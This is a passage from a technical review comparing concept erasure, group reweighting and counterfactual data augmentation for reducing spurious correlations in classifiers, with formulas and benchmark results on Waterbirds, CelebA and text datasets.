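| SCER | 91.2% | 91.4% | 86.7% | 73.6% |

SCER beats group DRO by 12.6 points on Waterbirds but by only 0.5 to 2.4 points on the other datasets. Its lead over the best competing method is at most 1.1 points on any dataset. Park and colleagues also took many of the competing methods' figures from other papers, so differences in tuning could affect the comparison. The strongest evidence for SCER is its consistency across the four datasets, but the comparison includes no erasure method.

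The loss may also not match the theorem, because Park and colleagues take the absolute value of each coordinate in the differences between group averages. A background difference of (1, −1) becomes (1, 1). A head with weights (1, −1) responds strongly to the real difference but has zero alignment with (1, 1), so S would not penalise it.

### Choosing between them

If every training example has a concept label and the head can be refitted, group-weighted training on the unmodified representation is the baseline an erasure method has to beat. It is simple, and it matched or outperformed JSE on each of the three benchmarks. Four conditions can change which method is preferable.

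**Strength of the correlation.** On Waterbirds, JSE and group weighting help about equally when the background matches the bird type in 60% to 90% of images. At 95%, group weighting is safer. At 100%, neither works, because the minority groups are empty and the data can't be used to distinguish background from bird type. The remaining options are to collect new data or have a person select learned features to ablate.

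**Size of the smallest group.** The effective sample size is quick to check before training. If it is far below the number of dimensions, a group-weighted head will probably be noisy. Reducing the number of dimensions may help. An eraser may also help, because the head can then learn from all the examples with equal weight, but the eraser's estimate also depends on the rare examples, as JSE's drop at 95% shows. Subsampling is reasonable only if the smallest group is large compared with the number of weights in the head.

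The choice of method depends on which labels are available. A balanced held-out set with concept labels is enough for deep feature reweighting, and whitening is worth trying alongside it. With a few hundred randomly chosen labels, JSE or reweighting with inferred groups is more promising than fitting a head on the labelled examples alone. Without concept labels, class balancing and whitening are good first steps because they take little compute.

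Reweighting requires training the head or the network. An eraser can instead edit the input of a fixed head, such as a language model's output layer. The eraser's range then matters, and SPLINCE may be a better choice than LEACE.

The concept's meaning can override all four conditions. When the task partly needs a concept, such as negation, reweighting is the better choice because the concept can still be read from the representation.

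## Comparing erasure with counterfactual examples

Reweighting cannot help when the training data contain no exceptions to the correlation. Counterfactual examples supply these exceptions by copying training examples and changing only the concept. A copy keeps its original label if the concept is spurious, but the edit may change the correct label if the task partly depends on the concept, as with negation.

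### Making the edits

The easiest edits are word swaps from a fixed list. For example, swapping the pronoun in the biography "Mary is a nurse. She trained in Leeds." gives "Mary is a nurse. He trained in Leeds." The label is still "nurse", but a classifier can infer the original gender from the name. *Tackling Bias in Pre-trained Language Models* (2023) lists a variant called names intervention, which also swaps first names, so "Mary" might become "Mark". The same technique works for other concepts with a clear vocabulary. For religion, *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) gives the example of exchanging "church" and "mosque".

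Images need more work. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, relied on people to mark the object, for instance with a box, and then altered either the object or its surroundings. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, a paper from July 2026, automated the process. For a landbird in a forest, it works as follows:

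1. An object detector finds the bird, and a segmentation model marks its exact pixels.
2. An image generator fills in everything else from a text prompt, such as one for a calm blue ocean.
3. A program pastes the original bird back with a softened edge.
4. The detector looks for the bird again, and the program discards the image if the detector can't find it.

The result is the same landbird over water. Its task label stays the same, and its concept label changes from land to water.

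### Three ways to use a pair

The simplest use is to add the edited copies to the training data. If the concept agrees with the label in a share p of the examples, and the engineer edits a random share f of them, the new agreement is

$$p'=\frac{p+f(1-p)}{1+f}$$

At 95% agreement, editing every example brings the figure down to 50%, but editing a tenth of them only brings it down to 87%.

Another use is to pull the two members of each pair together. For a linear head w and pairs with representations z and z′, the training loss gains a penalty on the difference in the head's scores:

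$$\frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(w\cdot\delta_j)^2,\qquad \delta_j=z_j-z_j'$$

Here k is the number of pairs and λ is a setting. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) instead used a small set of pairs to correct the gradient during training.

The differences δ can also give an eraser its direction.

### Why a pair separates the concept from the task

Suppose the representation is z = mu + sv plus noise, where m is the task feature, s is the concept, and u and v are their directions. As in the earlier worked example, m and s are each +1 or −1 equally often and have correlation ρ. The average representations of the two concept groups then differ by

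$$2(v+\rho u)$$

Mean projection and LEACE delete this direction, which contains more of the task as the correlation ρ rises. At ρ = 1 it is 2(u + v), and no calculation on the original data can separate the two parts. Two examples that differ only in the concept have the same m and the same noise, so their difference is 2v, whatever the value of ρ. Editing an example to create such a pair adds information that the dataset lacks, namely which change leaves the label alone.

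Imperfect pairs still help. If a fifth of the edits accidentally change the task feature along with the concept, in the direction of the usual correlation, the main direction of the pair differences is (0.23, 0.97) in (u, v) coordinates. This direction is tilted 13 degrees towards the task, compared with 39 degrees for the difference between the group averages at ρ = 0.8. In the worked example, deleting the pair direction leaves 93% accuracy in the majority groups, compared with 98% for perfect pairs and 62% for an eraser fitted on the training data.

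The argument applies only to edits that keep the label. If someone edits a text so that its label flips while the spurious concept stays the same, the difference between the two representations is 2u, and deleting that direction would remove the label information.

### GRIT: an eraser fitted on pairs

Bolukbasi and colleagues' word pairs, such as "she" and "he", were an early source of erasure directions. According to *GRADIEND* (2025), the 2020 method SentDebias extended the idea to sentences by swapping such words and estimating a subspace from the results.

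Bai, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *GRIT*, studied pairs that are few and noisy. Their method computes the matrix

$$\Sigma=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\delta_j\delta_j^{\top}$$

and deletes its r leading eigenvectors from every representation before fitting the head. For perfect pairs in the worked example, Σ has a single non-zero entry, for the concept's coordinate. The penalty in the previous formula equals λw^⊤Σw, so it discourages every direction in which the pairs differ, including directions that contain only noise. GRIT removes the leading directions completely and leaves the others alone.

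The Waterbirds experiment by Bai and colleagues is one of the few that use the same pairs in all three ways. They took 240 majority images, put each bird on the opposite background, and replaced the original 240 minority images with these copies. For every method, they then trained a linear head on frozen CLIP representations of the same 4,795 labelled images. Only the methods in the last two columns were given the pairings. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

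| Training objective | Pairs as plain data | Scores pulled together | Differences projected out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.7% | 66.8% | 70.1% |
| Group DRO | 79.8% | 81.7% | 81.9% |

Projection added 17 points to ordinary training but only 2 to group DRO, where its lead over the penalty was within the noise. Group DRO without pair information did better than ordinary training with projection. If the groups have labels, balancing them matters more here than which pair method is used.

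On coloured digits, where the link between colour and label was reversed at test time, accuracy was 17.0% with ordinary training, 57.2% with the penalty and 67.9% with projection. A quarter of the labels in that dataset are deliberately wrong, so a classifier that read every digit correctly would reach 75%.

Bai and colleagues proved that the error in estimating the subspace shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of pairs, and grows with the noise in the pairs relative to the weakest concept direction. Their analysis assumes that stable and unstable features occupy perpendicular subspaces. If u and v are not perpendicular, deleting v also removes part of u, however good the pairs are.

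Conversely, *MUtE* (2026) shows that an ideal eraser implies a mapping from each representation to its counterpart with another concept value. In the earlier four-point dataset, for example, LEACE sends (1, 2) and (1, 0), the same bird on two backgrounds, to the same point. But erasure alone doesn't replace the old value with a new one. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for measuring how concepts influence language models, therefore used LEACE only on a medical dataset in which a symptom can be absent, and did not apply it to concepts such as gender.

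### Augmentation against erasure on the same data

Few studies compare a fitted eraser with augmentation on the same data. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. Its method moves an image's representation along one direction, and a diffusion model turns the result back into an image. If the edit flips the classifier's decision, a teacher checks whether the task feature changed. If the feature changed, the method discards the edited image. Otherwise, it adds the edited image to the training data with the original image's label.

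The table compares augmentation with projecting out the concept's direction, using a linear head on the same frozen network. In the training data, the concept predicted the label in 98% of examples. The results are given as *Gain*, the share of the distance to 100% that a method closes in the unweighted average of the group accuracies. If that average started at 60%, a Gain of 50 would mean it rose to 80%.

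| Dataset | Task and concept | Projection | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Brightness of a small square; brightness of the background | 53.4 | 84.7 |
| CelebA | Blond hair; gender | 22.6 | 70.6 |

Bender and colleagues attribute the gap to the network spreading a concept over redundant directions, of which the projection removes only one. That makes the result weak evidence against erasure in general. They chose the direction by aligning a set of perpendicular directions with the annotated attributes, a method that lacks LEACE's guarantee. Augmentation also used information that the projection lacked, because its teacher was a classifier trained without the spurious correlation. The figures come from a single random seed and do not include worst-group results.

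Another erasure method in the same paper, P-ClArC, estimates the direction of an unwanted feature from labelled examples and projects it out. With a separately trained network, it had a Gain of 56.2 on Square, compared with 80.1 for augmentation. On photographs of crocodiles and lizards, where the concept was the whole setting, P-ClArC lowered accuracy (−5.0), while augmentation had a Gain of 16.3.

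*Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models* (2023) applied INLP to text data augmented with word swaps and found no large improvement from the combination.

These experiments do not show that either method is better in general. Augmentation beat erasing a single direction fitted on labels, but projection beat plain augmentation when the directions came from the counterfactual pairs. Accuracies also cannot be compared across papers, because Bai and colleagues trained only a linear head on frozen representations, while other studies trained whole networks.

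### Generative randomisation

Yadav and colleagues generated four new backgrounds for every Waterbirds training image, two with water and two with land. If every new background matches its prompt, adding the generated images to the originals lowers the share of images in which bird and background agree from 95% to 59%. They then trained a ResNet-50 in two stages.

The self-supervised stage uses no task labels. It takes two versions of the same bird on different generated backgrounds and trains the encoder to make their representations more similar to each other than to those of other birds:

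$$\ell=-\log\frac{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(z,z^{+})/\tau}}{\sum_{n}e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(z,z_n)/\tau}}$$

Here z⁺ is the other version of the same bird, the sum runs over z⁺ and all the other images in the batch, and τ is 0.2. If the similarity is 0.9 for the matching version and 0.5 for the only other image, the loss is 0.13. With two water prompts and two land prompts, a third of randomly chosen pairs would have the same kind of background, and those pairs provide little information about the difference between land and water.

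The second stage trains the network on the task, with two rounds of group-balanced training followed by group DRO. The table gives worst-group accuracy. Decompose-and-Compose is an earlier method that recombines parts of existing images.

| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.8% | 61.3% | 74.9% |
| Group DRO | 91.6% | 67.1% | 76.1% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 92.3% | 72.8% | 87.3% |
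| Decompose-and-Compose | 92.4% | 78.3% | 84.9% |
| Generative randomisation | 92.5% | 81.7% | 87.4% |

On Waterbirds, the lead over the two closest methods is smaller than the variation between runs. Deep feature reweighting gets almost the same result by refitting the classifier head, without generating any images. The clearest gain is on MetaShift, where the test images show cats and dogs in a setting absent from training.

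Without the self-supervised stage, Waterbirds accuracy fell to 89.6%, slightly below group DRO without generated images, so adding the images as plain data brought no visible benefit there. Accuracy fell further, to 85.8%, when all layers of the network had the same learning rate in the second stage, so the self-supervised stage was not the most important component.

### Human-edited text

In 2020, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked people to change sentence pairs as little as possible so that the correct label flipped. They hoped a classifier would learn to use the edited words and ignore the rest. This work is now mainly of historical interest, but newer methods share its weakness.

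Joshi and He (2021) identified the problem in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. In one of their examples, the first sentence describes two children eating a pizza, and the second says that the two children are eating something. An editor can turn this entailment into a contradiction by changing either "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If editors change only verbs, the number is the same on both sides of every pair, so it looks as irrelevant as a truly spurious feature.

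One experiment compared RoBERTa trained on 1,400 examples, half of them edited by inserting words, with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 unedited examples. The table shows accuracy on different kinds of edited sentences.

| Edit in the test examples | Unedited training data | Trained on insertions |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 74.9% | 79.3% |
| Replaced words | 75.2% | 67.8% |
| Negation | 69.3% | 55.0% |

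In their linear model, editing only some of the task features can be worse than not editing at all. With unit variances, this happens when the edited features account for less than about 77% of the squared strength of the task signal.

Editors also often created contradictions by adding "not", which reinforced the existing shortcut of predicting contradiction from negation. On test sentences where negation did not mean contradiction, accuracy fell from 57.5% to 49.6%. However, accuracy on MultiNLI rose as Joshi and He included more kinds of edits while keeping the number of examples fixed. They suggested having language models propose varied edits for people to label, and later studies, such as Ravuru and Srivastava's, use language models to write the edits.

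### When edits go wrong

Editing an image to change a spurious feature can also change its correct label. A generator trained on correlated data may turn a blond woman into a dark-haired man when the engineer asked only for a man. If the edited copy keeps the label "blond", the classifier trains on a false label. Bender and colleagues therefore need a teacher to judge every image. They also tried a less laborious version, in which a person judges each direction once. This did not reduce performance on Square, but on CelebA the Gain fell from 32.7 to 20.9, because a single judgment about a direction is wrong for the images that are exceptions.

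**The edit misses part of the concept or a second concept.** In UrbanCars, a dataset of composite images, both the background and a nearby object predict the type of car. Bai and colleagues tested GRIT with different sets of 256 pairs. Worst-group accuracy was 56.7% when the pairs changed only the background, 43.8% when they changed only the object, and 71.9% when half changed the background and half changed the object. The background pairs also lowered accuracy on images with an unusual object from 76.0% to 68.4%, so the classifier apparently came to rely more on the object. The advantage of mixing the two kinds of pairs shrank to 2.4 points when Bai and colleagues tuned the method on validation data weighted like the training set.

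Generators leave traces in the images they edit, and a network can combine these traces with the background to recover the shortcut. If all the cats outdoors are generated and all the dogs outdoors are real, an outdoor image with signs of editing must show a cat. Yadav and colleagues generated both kinds of background for every image in Waterbirds, which makes this less likely. Generators can also change too much of an image. When Bender and colleagues added railway tracks to pictures of trains, the edits often rearranged the whole scene.

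Failed detections can also distort the data. Yadav and colleagues' Waterbirds training set has 39 fewer images than the standard one, and all 39 missing images show waterbirds on water. The detector probably failed to find those birds.

Kumar and colleagues point out that for most sensitive or spurious concepts, nobody knows the right change to make to the input. Rewriting a tweet in another dialect, for example, changes its vocabulary, grammar and spelling, and may change its tone, which a sentiment classifier needs. Generative language models can produce edited texts, as Kumar and colleagues note in their paper on AutoACER, but even a fluent rewrite may change more than the dialect.

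Real examples can sometimes be used instead of edits. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) pairs images that differ in one concept, using the one-to-one matching with the smallest total distance between their representations. When the goal is to remove a spurious concept, images should be matched within one task class, or the pairs will differ in the task too. The average difference over all the pairs equals the difference between the two groups' averages, however the images are matched, so matching doesn't help an eraser that uses only this average. It can help GRIT, because closer matches reduce the noise in Σ.

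### Costs and labels

An eraser needs concept labels but no edits. Augmentation needs a way to edit the concept, and often concept labels too.

| Method | Concept labels | What else it needs | Main computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word swaps | None for making the edits | A word list | Retraining |
| Yadav and colleagues | Training and validation data | A detector and an image generator | About 19,000 generated images for Waterbirds, then training |
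| Bender and colleagues | Optional, for finding directions | A generator suited to the data, and a teacher | About 14 images per second on CelebA, then fine-tuning |
| GRIT | Validation data, for choosing settings | Pairs | One matrix decomposition and a new head |
| LEACE | The examples used for fitting, preferably balanced across groups | Nothing | Often under a second |

Generating counterfactual examples used to be the main obstacle. At the speeds Bender and colleagues measured, the strongest older method would take about 14 hours to edit 1,000 CelebA images on one graphics processor, while their own would take 70 seconds once the generator exists. The cost of human editing is harder to estimate. Joshi and He cite one study that found edited questions worthwhile only if they were much cheaper than new ones, and another that found the two cost about the same.

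With complete concept labels and enough minority examples, a balanced head or an eraser fitted on balanced groups takes less work to try than a generator. Counterfactual edits are most valuable when the minority groups are empty. Bender and colleagues tested this case on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which the hospital predicted the tumour label in every training example. Because the training data could not separate tumour from hospital, the teacher supplied that distinction. Augmentation closed 35% of the distance to perfect average group accuracy, with a spread of 10 points between runs.

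Adding edited examples does not make the concept unreadable, so an organisation that has to hide gender from outside users still needs an eraser.
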